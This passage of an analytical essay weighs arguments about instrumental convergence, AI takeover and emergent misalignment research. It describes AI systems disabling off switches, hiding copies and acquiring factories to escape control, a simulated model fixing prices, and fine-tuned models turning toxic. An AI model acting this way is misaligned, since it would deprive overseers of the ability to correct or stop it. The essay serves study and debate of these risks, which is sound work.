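Russell replied in the debate that changing the problem does not refute the solution to the original one. In the MDP he had defined, pressing the button is optimal even without any of the emotions that Zador and LeCun said nobody would be foolish enough to build in. He found the protector robots frightening and pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes safety researchers are trying to prevent.

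The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, understood Russell to be worried that the protectors would carry weapons and might have misaligned objectives of their own. LeCun answered that they would resemble police rather than an army, with jurisdiction only over other AI systems. His intention seems reasonable, but it assumes that someone can give the protectors the right objective, which is the problem they are meant to solve.

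Zador is right that the coffee example doesn't show that real robots would attack people, since it leaves out most of what makes attacking people a bad idea. But his objection makes the robot's restraint depend on the balance of power. If its makers improve the robot until the risk from retaliation falls from 0.05 to 0.005, pressing the button yields 0.995. The robot then attacks, although its goal hasn't changed. People who had watched it behave well for years would have had no warning, because a robot that cared about the human would have behaved the same way.

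Bostrom had made the same point about a system that calculates the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it expected more digits from destroying the human species, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Fear of retaliation protects people only while they can retaliate effectively. LeCun would answer that people can make their defences more capable too, so r need not fall if defences keep pace.

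Suppose that the robot's expected reward is 0.999 if it shields its switch with Zador's forcefield and 0.998 if it attacks the human, who might retaliate. The robot would put up the forcefield and hurt nobody, but people could no longer stop it. Russell's argument therefore more strongly supports the prediction that a machine would escape human control than the prediction that it would be violent.

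### From a coffee robot to a catastrophe

A robot that disabled one person to get a cup of coffee would have a serious product defect, but it would not threaten humanity. The catastrophic version of the argument needs four further premises: the systems pursue goals consistently, their goals give too little weight to people, they are capable enough to overcome opposition, and no peaceful route serves their goals as well. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent.

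Omohundro expects AI systems to pursue their goals consistently because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel without getting anywhere better. Competitors can exploit such preferences, so economic competition tends to remove them, as natural selection does in animals. An AI system that could examine its own design might also correct weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. In the limit, it would behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

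Bostrom is more cautious. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs and may save effort. That seems right, since the pressure to be consistent can only be as strong as the losses from inconsistency. A more practical reason to expect goal-directed systems is that people will ask for them. Elliot Olds, a participant in the 2019 debate, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market.

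Russell expects badly chosen goals because AI researchers normally assume the objective is fixed and known, then build machines to achieve it. Anything the objective leaves out is liable to suffer, as the atmosphere does when a factory maximises its profits. LeCun had cited Facebook as evidence that companies can correct bad objectives, since it stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that the episode proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that connected with billions of people.

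They are both right about Facebook, but the case doesn't test instrumental convergence. The company could change its software's objective because the software did nothing to prevent the change. Russell predicts trouble from a system that can tell when someone is about to change its objective and can interfere.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a different failure, because they think current training methods give developers little control over what a superintelligence would end up valuing. In *Instrumental Convergence*, they write that it might care about ten million strange things, none of which would be best achieved by having happy, free, living humans. This is a prediction about training, which the instrumental argument alone does not support. The large number of values may even weaken their prediction slightly, since the more things a system cares about, the more likely some of them involve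 people. However, a system could value something involving people without wanting them to be well off.

They answer Zador as part of their case for great capability. They imagine a system that avoids arousing suspicion until it has copies running where its developers can't see them. It hides some copies where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, so that it would survive even if people shut down the internet. It hires people for small tasks that each look innocent, and gradually acquires its own factories and supply chains. In the coffee example, this corresponds to lowering r before pressing the button.

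Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an exercise in taking the AI's perspective, not a forecast of particular steps. It shows that a capable planner need not accept the present risk of retaliation as fixed, but not that any system could get through every stage undiscovered. They also believe a young AI could be forced to act prematurely by the prospect of people building a competing superintelligence. If so, some early attempts would probably fail in public, giving people a warning.

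### Why trade might not protect people

The last premise is that the system has no peaceful option that serves it as well as harming people. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, living alongside humans would not serve it as well because people could build another superintelligence, which might claim a share of the available resources or destroy the first one. Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that once a group had agreed on how to divide the resources, its members would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

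That reply assumes that powerful systems could make and keep agreements with one another, so it is not an argument against coexistence in general. It implies that humans would need enough bargaining power to be included. The system could also prevent rivals without killing anyone, for instance by taking control of the factories that make advanced chips and otherwise leaving people alone. A prediction that everyone would die needs a further reason, usually the resources that people occupy or the trouble they could still cause.

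The economic law of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo, seems to offer some reassurance. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 circuit boards or 100 blankets, while a person can make one board or two blankets. To make a blanket, the AI gives up one board, while the person gives up only half a board. If the AI buys blankets from the person for three-quarters of a board each, both gain.

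The calculation assumes that the AI leaves the person alive and with a workshop. Yudkowsky disputes this assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He writes that Ricardo's law did not keep horses out of the glue factory when cars arrived, and did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Suppose the land that supports one person brings the AI goods worth 10 through trade, but would bring in 1,000 if the AI covered it with solar panels. Trading is better for the AI than ignoring the person, but taking the land is better still, unless resistance would cost it more than 990. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people whose property is already secure, but does not protect that property.

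AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* is more hopeful. Ants could do useful work such as cleaning, and people fail to trade with them largely because the two can't communicate. Humans and AI systems can, so people might still be useful to AI systems that had taken all power from them. This is a good reply to the claim that a weaker party has nothing to offer, but it does less to answer Yudkowsky's objection that people may cost more to keep than their work is worth, as became true of many horses even though they could follow instructions.

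An AI system might have to give up very little to spare people. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could use the rest of the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Yudkowsky doesn't think this would save anyone, and he is right that even a tiny loss would give a completely indifferent system a reason not to spare Earth. But a system that cared about people even slightly could accept that loss. Whether the system is completely indifferent therefore matters much more to the prediction that people would go extinct than to the prediction that they would lose control. However, the loss would be that small only after the system had expanded into space. While it still depended on Earth for its power and factories, leaving people alone would mean giving up a far larger share of its resources, and people would be better placed to interfere.

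## The view that instrumental pressure is weaker than claimed

Russell's coffee robot disables a person for a gain of 0.01 because it values only coffee. An agent that also valued other things might see the same advantage and not take it. Several philosophers criticize the instrumental argument on these grounds. They accept that power would help most agents achieve most goals, but deny that catastrophe follows.

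### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad sets out this criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a June 2026 paper. He is responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith expects aligned agents to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. In his argument, some of the misaligned agents would seek power over people, and the problem would grow until humanity permanently lost control of its future.

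Thorstad thinks that this argument relies on instrumental convergence and that people use the term for claims of very different strength. He distinguishes three of these claims and compares pursuing power with pursuing money.

| Claim | What it means | The comparison with money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals | Money would help most people with their goals |
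| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people seek total control over everyone else |

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad replies that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He might sometimes bend these scruples, but he would not abandon them for a large gain. An agent usually has many goals, so even if power would serve one of them, the agent may not seek it at the expense of the rest. World domination is even further from ordinary ambition, since most people don't expect to achieve it and most wouldn't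 want it anyway.

The condition that he could get away with it matters. Zador's robot left people alone because they might retaliate, so it would become dangerous once it could defeat them. But someone who leaves the bank alone out of concern for its customers will do so even when the alarm is broken.

The example shows that Goal Pursuit doesn't follow automatically from Goal Realization. But it relies on the values of a fairly decent person, and whether AI systems will have such values is part of the dispute. Thorstad answers that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim that needs a strong argument. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone, but it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

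Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also in one respect a stronger claim than a pessimist needs, because it concerns a wide range of agents, while a single system could cause a catastrophe if nobody were able to stop it. The few humans who want to rule the world mostly fail because other people oppose them. AI systems with better values might oppose a bad one in the same way, but this would be less likely if most systems were copies of one model and shared its faults.

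### How misaligned a system would have to be

Carlsmith and others argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by claiming that people will deploy many misaligned agents and that such agents would tend to seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that misalignment can be very mild. On the usual definitions, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody expects it to overthrow governments.

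He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it may give that harm great weight, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. Suppose the warehouse system gains one point for each order it dispatches. It would be underweighting the harm if it subtracted only 100 points for taking control away from humanity. Swamping would occur if it subtracted a billion points but could dispatch ten billion orders by taking over the world economy.

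However, even the small error in the green tea example could have serious consequences. Suppose the system values each extra cup at 0.001 points more than it should, and counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a billion points. If it took control and made eight billion people drink ten extra cups a day, they would drink about 29 trillion extra cups in a year. The error would add about 29 billion points, which outweighs the penalty, because the system adds up cups without limit. If it cared less about each further cup, as people do with most things, the error could stay harmless. Whether a mild fault has mild consequences therefore depends on how the system adds up value and how much it is able to do. Thorstad could reasonably ask for evidence that trained systems add up value without limit.

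The usual evidence for severe misalignment comes from two kinds of training failure. In one, developers reward a measure that differs from what they want. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. Actual cases are less serious, such as an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see and put a bucket over its head. In the other kind, called goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but produces unwanted behaviour elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in an environment with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, which had learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, caused deforestation when they were scarce.

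Thorstad finds these cases far too mild to support a prediction of catastrophe, and he expects misgeneralisation to become less common as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He also tried Russell's scenario on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, answering that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

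This is good evidence against the old idea that a machine would understand only the literal wording of its instructions. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would act, because the model was only answering a question about a plan that anyone would recognise as monstrous. Claude Opus 4.6 could presumably have explained what was wrong with price-fixing, yet it fixed prices in the simulated business. Price-fixing is far less extreme than seizing control of humanity, though, so the episode does little to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

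In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and maintains that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. But those inputs presumably include real opportunities to escape human control, and nobody can safely give a powerful system many of those as a test.

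### What an agent with random desires would do

Like Tarsney, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow represented ignorance of an AI's goals by choosing them at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to work out what an ideally rational agent with such goals would tend to do. He found that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more choices later. The second of these is on Bostrom's list as goal-content integrity, but Gallow found no general bias toward the other items, such as improving itself or acquiring resources.

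Suppose an agent can choose among three actions. One leads to a known outcome, and each of the others leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. All five outcomes have random values, drawn independently from the same bell curve. The action with the known outcome will be the best of the three about 37 per cent of the time, instead of a third of the time, because the value of each other action is an average of two random values, which tends to lie closer to the middle than a single value does. It will also be the worst about 37 per cent of the time. So there is a bias against chance, but anyone who used it to predict the agent's choice would usually be wrong.

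The preference for later choices can be stronger. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one it likes best, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will prefer to stay on. This preference favours harming people only if harming them keeps more outcomes open, and Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove some outcomes, because the agent could have fewer others to interact with. If the agent could reach four outcomes alongside people and three different ones without them, it would prefer to keep people in four cases out of seven. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. The warehouse system might decline to switch itself off without wanting to guard against every small chance that someone else would switch it off.

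*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) reports Gallow's conclusion that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some "grains of truth", but not nearly enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. This seems right about the default, but it is not very reassuring about the risk, since even the agent in the last example would prefer a world without people in three cases out of seven. Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. As with Tarsney's random goals, the results are weak evidence about trained systems.

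Other philosophers dispute the bias toward keeping the same desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a peer-reviewed article, denies that a rational agent must preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals.

This may be correct about what counts as irrational, but it doesn't settle what a system would do. Omohundro's chess robot would still refuse to be changed to value checkers, because it would make that choice while it cared only about chess. The argument leaves room for other designs, in which a system drops a goal without first considering whether doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved.

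Salib argued in 2024 that a rational AI system might not want to create a more powerful version of itself, because it could not guarantee that the new version would share its goals. Salib and Goldstein write that the system would face the same problem that human developers face now. Self-improvement and goal preservation, both on Bostrom's list, therefore conflict, since the more an agent wants to protect its goals, the more it has to lose from a radical upgrade. The conflict would disappear for a system that had solved the alignment problem for its own successors, or that could make itself smarter in small steps and check each one.

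### How much power a goal gives a reason to seek

How much power an agent would want depends partly on what it means for something to help with a goal. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom never settles this. Almost all philosophers agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, someone in the rain has a reason to put up an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but not if they want to get wet or the umbrella is full of holes.

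As Sharadin restates Bostrom's argument, acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligence might have, so almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire them. The argument is valid, but it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and on a fit-based account, it does so if it fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports Bostrom's premise, and concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give people no reason to be scared.

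One difficulty for a probabilistic account is specifying which alternative an action is compared with. Suppose the warehouse system wants to dispatch 1,000 orders tonight and has a 90 per cent chance of doing so if it changes nothing. Buying the warehouse next door would raise the chance to 95 per cent, and renting two more robots would raise it to 99. The purchase makes success more likely compared with doing nothing, but less likely compared with renting the robots. Buying every warehouse in the country might even lower the chance, because of the time and trouble it would take. So even if extra resources are useful, extreme amounts may not be more useful than modest ones.

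Sharadin acknowledges that finding one goal that needs no resources would not refute Bostrom, who claims only that his thesis holds for a wide range of goals and situations. A defender of the thesis also doesn't need an account of promotion. If seizing a continent had the highest expected utility, an expected-utility maximiser would try to seize it, whether or not this counted as promoting its goal. The objection therefore weakens the general argument about almost all goals more than it weakens a particular calculation such as Russell's, although anyone who relies on such a calculation has to supply the numbers for it.

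Philosophers have more often used this kind of reasoning to reach hopeful conclusions. On one common reading, Kant argued that people have a duty to help one another because any limited being, whatever its goals, will sometimes need help. John Rawls argued that people would want certain basic goods whatever their idea of a good life, and drew principles of justice from this. Sharadin contrasts their optimism with Bostrom's pessimism. The difference seems to come largely from how much power they imagine the agent has, since Kant's argument applies to beings that need help and Bostrom is worried about one that might not need it.

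In October 2026, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong attacked the thesis more broadly in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026). Arepo suspects that no definition of "instrumental convergence" can be repaired, and that the term has always been too murky to yield real predictions. Even on the most charitable interpretation, Arepo thinks it is a poor guide to how AI systems behave, and that people misuse it to explain events such as the attack on Hugging Face. Arepo also places the thesis among sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, most of which have turned out false, and warns that too much attention to takeover scenarios may do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

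Arepo disclaims expertise and calls the essay a work in progress. The complaint about murkiness is partly justified, since people do go from saying that power is useful to forecasting catastrophe. But Thorstad's three claims are clear enough to assess separately, so the ambiguity seems fixable. The poor record of armchair predictions is a reason to distrust a confident forecast of takeover. It is a weaker reason to doubt a conditional claim, such as the claim that an agent will disable its off switch if it values only coffee and can do so without any downside. That claim is true, but it is hard to find out which real systems resemble the agent.

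### Many goals or many plans

Some people who expect catastrophe think the danger comes from the tasks an AI would carry out rather than from its goals. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, made this argument in 2023. He imagines picking a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological aim. One such aim is whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. Bensinger thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, even if it didn't come from a mind that hates humans. His reason is that most ways of making such an enormous change would involve so much power and disruption that people would survive only if the plan included steps to protect them.

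Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on power-seeking, replies that this argument mixes up two ideas. Instrumental convergence is about what most *goals* have in common. Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a very difficult aim are dangerous, whatever the goal of the system carrying them out, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Turner argues that both ideas require assumptions about the AI's psychology, meaning how it selects what to do.

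The world determines which plans are available. In Turner's illustration, someone stands in a hallway with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, and each room has a door that only lets people in. Whatever they want, they can't have both fruits in the next few minutes, but the layout doesn't determine which room they will choose. Similarly, the world may make a safe plan less likely to succeed than a dangerous one, but the planner decides whether to accept the lower chance. If a task had no safe solution, the danger would lie in attempting it, while all the danger would come from the planner if safe solutions were easy to find. Turner and Bensinger are mostly arguing about tasks between these extremes.

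Both of them have a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose a million plans would achieve the aim, and all but 1,000 would kill everyone. A planner that picked among them at random would choose a lethal one 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the planner checks each plan and wrongly accepts only one lethal plan in a thousand. It would accept 999 lethal plans and 1,000 safe ones, so if it picked at random from those, it would still choose a lethal one about half the time. Bensinger is right that, if dangerous plans vastly outnumber safe ones, a planner has to be extremely good at avoiding them. But if the planner started from methods that scientists already use, the proportion of lethal plans in the whole set would hardly matter, because the planner would never consider most of them.

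In a discussion of Turner's argument, one reader defended Bensinger with an analogy from physics. If an open sliding door connects two gas containers of equal size, somebody who closes it will not trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because almost all arrangements of the particles are nearly even. This explanation holds even though a machine could, in principle, track the particles and move the door rapidly to let them through in only one direction. The reader suggested that the proportion of dangerous plans might likewise explain why an actual AI project went badly, even though a better planner was possible. The reader took no firm position on whether AI is like the gas.

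The gas analogy shows that merely pointing out that a safe planner is possible is a poor answer to Bensinger. But the reasoning about the gas depends on countless collisions scrambling the particles, and nothing comparable scrambles a language model's plans. A model learns to plan largely from human writing, so the first plans it produces will probably resemble things that people would do. The analogy would better fit a system that searched widely through unfamiliar strategies and kept whichever ones worked.

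Despite his criticism, Turner still sees a substantial risk from AI. In an August 2026 interview, Doom Debates' *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in four, though he also thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

### Training for success alone

Turner allows that a weaker version of Bensinger's claim might hold. Training a system hard for success could by default produce a planner that picks dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This version is about how a training method shapes the planner, so the critics' general point about psychology would no longer count against it.

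Grace (2021) describes how such training could make a system more goal-directed. The argument that inconsistent preferences are wasteful doesn't change a machine by itself. The machine can become more consistent if it reforms its own preferences to avoid the waste, or if designers and selection processes that aim at success favour consistent systems. A developer who keeps whichever version completes the most tasks may thus end up with a more single-minded system without having asked for one.

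Salib and Goldstein think this has become a more serious possibility. They argue that language models became good at reasoning mainly by imitating people, and that it is hard to picture such a model consuming the world to recount its user's paperclips. But reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check. They think this resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people often found bizarre, and that it might pull a model away from the human-like goals it learned by imitation.

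Thorstad's bank-robbery example would be least reassuring in this case. Suppose the warehouse system meets its quota in 95 per cent of training runs if it leaves the emergency stop alone, and in 99 per cent if it disables it. A test that scores only the quota will reward disabling the stop, even if the system can explain why that is wrong. The scruples the system learned from human writing might survive where they did not interfere with the task, since training would not push against them there, but they would be under the most pressure where keeping them meant failing the task.

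The objections about how much power is useful would still apply. A system trained to prove theorems gets no extra reward for money or control over people, because neither helps it prove the next theorem, so even very intensive training need not teach it to seek either. Training a system to run a business for months is different, because money, influence and freedom from interference would often raise its score. Gallow's question about people would also remain, since a system that wanted only to succeed would have a reason to cooperate with people as long as cooperation worked best.

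Salib and Goldstein add that a fairly human-like and well-aligned system could still come into conflict with people, as humans do with one another over scarce resources. Each side might attack because it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that both sides would have more to gain from peace. This might reduce the incentive to attack first, but only if courts could also enforce people's rights against the AI systems.

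## The view that models can learn a bias against humans

A model could also become hostile to people without anyone intending it. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of cruelty and includes many stories about machines that attack their makers. A model that learned to behave like one of those machines might be hostile even if it had no evolved drive to dominate and hostility was a bad way to achieve its goals.

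### How a model could pick up a hostile character

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as mostly selecting one of the many characters that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. The model can still imitate the others, so one that normally speaks as a helpful assistant can also write the murderer's lines in a thriller.

Further training could accidentally bring back the murderer. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest how in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Developers might fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) on bad advice about cars. Training strengthens whatever makes those examples more probable. The model could learn to give bad advice only about cars, or training could strengthen a character who would give bad advice about anything. The second change may be easier because the model already has such characters from pretraining.

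A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the speaker is a careful assistant with probability 0.98, a careless one with probability 0.015 and a malicious one with probability 0.005, and that these characters write insecure code 1, 30 and 80 per cent of the time. If the model treated each insecure program in its training as evidence about who was speaking, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the malicious character to 22 per cent after one program and 69 per cent after two. The numbers are invented and networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the example shows why narrow training could have broad effects, because the malicious character would also answer questions unrelated to code. It also suggests that a few good examples might make the careful assistant the most probable character again.

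### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. It even advocated enslaving humans, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026).

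Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made models broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

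They got a similar result from reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned on other subjects too. The reasoning of models trained this way sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This is good evidence for the account based on characters. The training supplied only scores, with no malicious text to copy, so the models must already have had these characters.

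Vetter and colleagues tested four smaller models whose weights are public. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a second copy on harmless advice about the same subject. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions 30 times each. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for the copies trained on harmless advice.

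These rates cover more than hostility to humans. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes anything illegal or unethical. Of their 44 test questions, only three ask for opinions about humans and five concern power, while many of the rest give the model a chance to offer dangerous advice. A model that recommends robbing a bank might not be hostile to humans. The answer about enslaving people is much closer to hostility, but the overall rates don't show how common such answers are. Their frequency may also depend on the training data, since Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

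### The characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of them recognisable to a person, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened each one to see what it did. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

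The researchers called the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the misalignment. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, nearly twice the rate that fine-tuning had produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no such effect. In a Llama model that had learned to give harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature connected with the assistant role cut misaligned answers from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent. These interventions are much better evidence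 of cause than a correlation would be, because they change only one feature.

The features seem to represent villains in general more than machines with a grievance against people. One that Vetter and colleagues weakened to good effect is labeled "AI Colonization Briefing", but others concern scheming, propaganda or megalomania, all human vices. Most involve pursuing power and treating ethical rules as obstacles. To see where the features might have come from, the researchers searched a million web pages for those that activated them most. They found fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and abuse, and blog posts full of mockery. They couldn't search the models' training data, which is secret, but it probably contains similar pages.

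However, when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on these pages about villains, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, misaligned answers never exceeded 5 per cent, and many answers became incoherent. They then had another model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on those made up to 10 per cent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned without much incoherence, compared with 4 per cent for questions and answers based on random pages. One explanation they offer is that fine-tuning links the role of the assistant to a character the model has already learned. A page about a villain doesn't do this well, because the villain isn't answering the user's question.

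### How much of the effect is real

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise how researchers measure emergent misalignment. Most studies use about 50 questions or fewer, and another language model grades the answers. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers with different models and slightly different cut-offs, the measured rate of misalignment varied from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Comparisons of rates from different studies may therefore mean very little.

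They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 per cent after training on toilet-themed text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any unusual training may undo some of a model's earlier safety training. The model would then seem to have acquired an evil character, but the cause would be different.

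Forgetting probably accounts for some, but not all, of the effect. Vetter and colleagues got misalignment rates of 23 to 27 per cent when they fine-tuned the same Llama model on harmful advice, roughly four to six times as high, although they graded the answers differently. Forgetting also does little to explain why strengthening one villainous feature has the same result without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and so had much less safety training to forget.

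The character a model had before fine-tuning also seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

### Whether stories about AI make AI worse

If models learn characters from text, then writing about dangerous AI might help to produce dangerous AI. A model trained on many predictions that AI will deceive its makers might learn that this is how an AI behaves, which is awkward for people who publish such warnings. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

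The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of words to remove most writing about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, or about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

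The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, was always one that would help with many different goals. The artificial documents covered situations from the first group of scenarios in the table, but not the second.

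| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45 per cent for ordinary web text is fairly close to no preference and does not show that the model leaned towards taking over. Removing text about AI improved the answers, but adding millions of documents about badly behaved AI made only a small difference in the scenarios they covered and none in the others. Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios that no document had described.

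These models had not yet been through post-training, which reduced misaligned choices in the three worse models. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But the harm did last in some versions where they added the documents about badly behaved AI at other stages.

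The experiment supports the general claim that text about AI affects how a model answers. It gives much less support to the specific fear that stories about evil machines will make AI systems evil. The researchers had the budget to train only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Most of the scenarios also concern deception, power and self-preservation, so a model could make a misaligned choice without any ill will towards people.

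*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that reading alone determines a model's character. The researchers had models choose which ship to send on trading voyages. One model, with about 110 billion parameters, first read 190 million tokens (words and parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, mixed with the same amount of ordinary text. The researchers then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit called for the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

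In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first. Another model, after reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the profitable ship anyway. If dispositions learned from reading are generally this fragile, a small amount of training on the job might override a dislike of people absorbed from science fiction, and might override kindness absorbed from uplifting stories just as easily. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

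### A preference for text by other models

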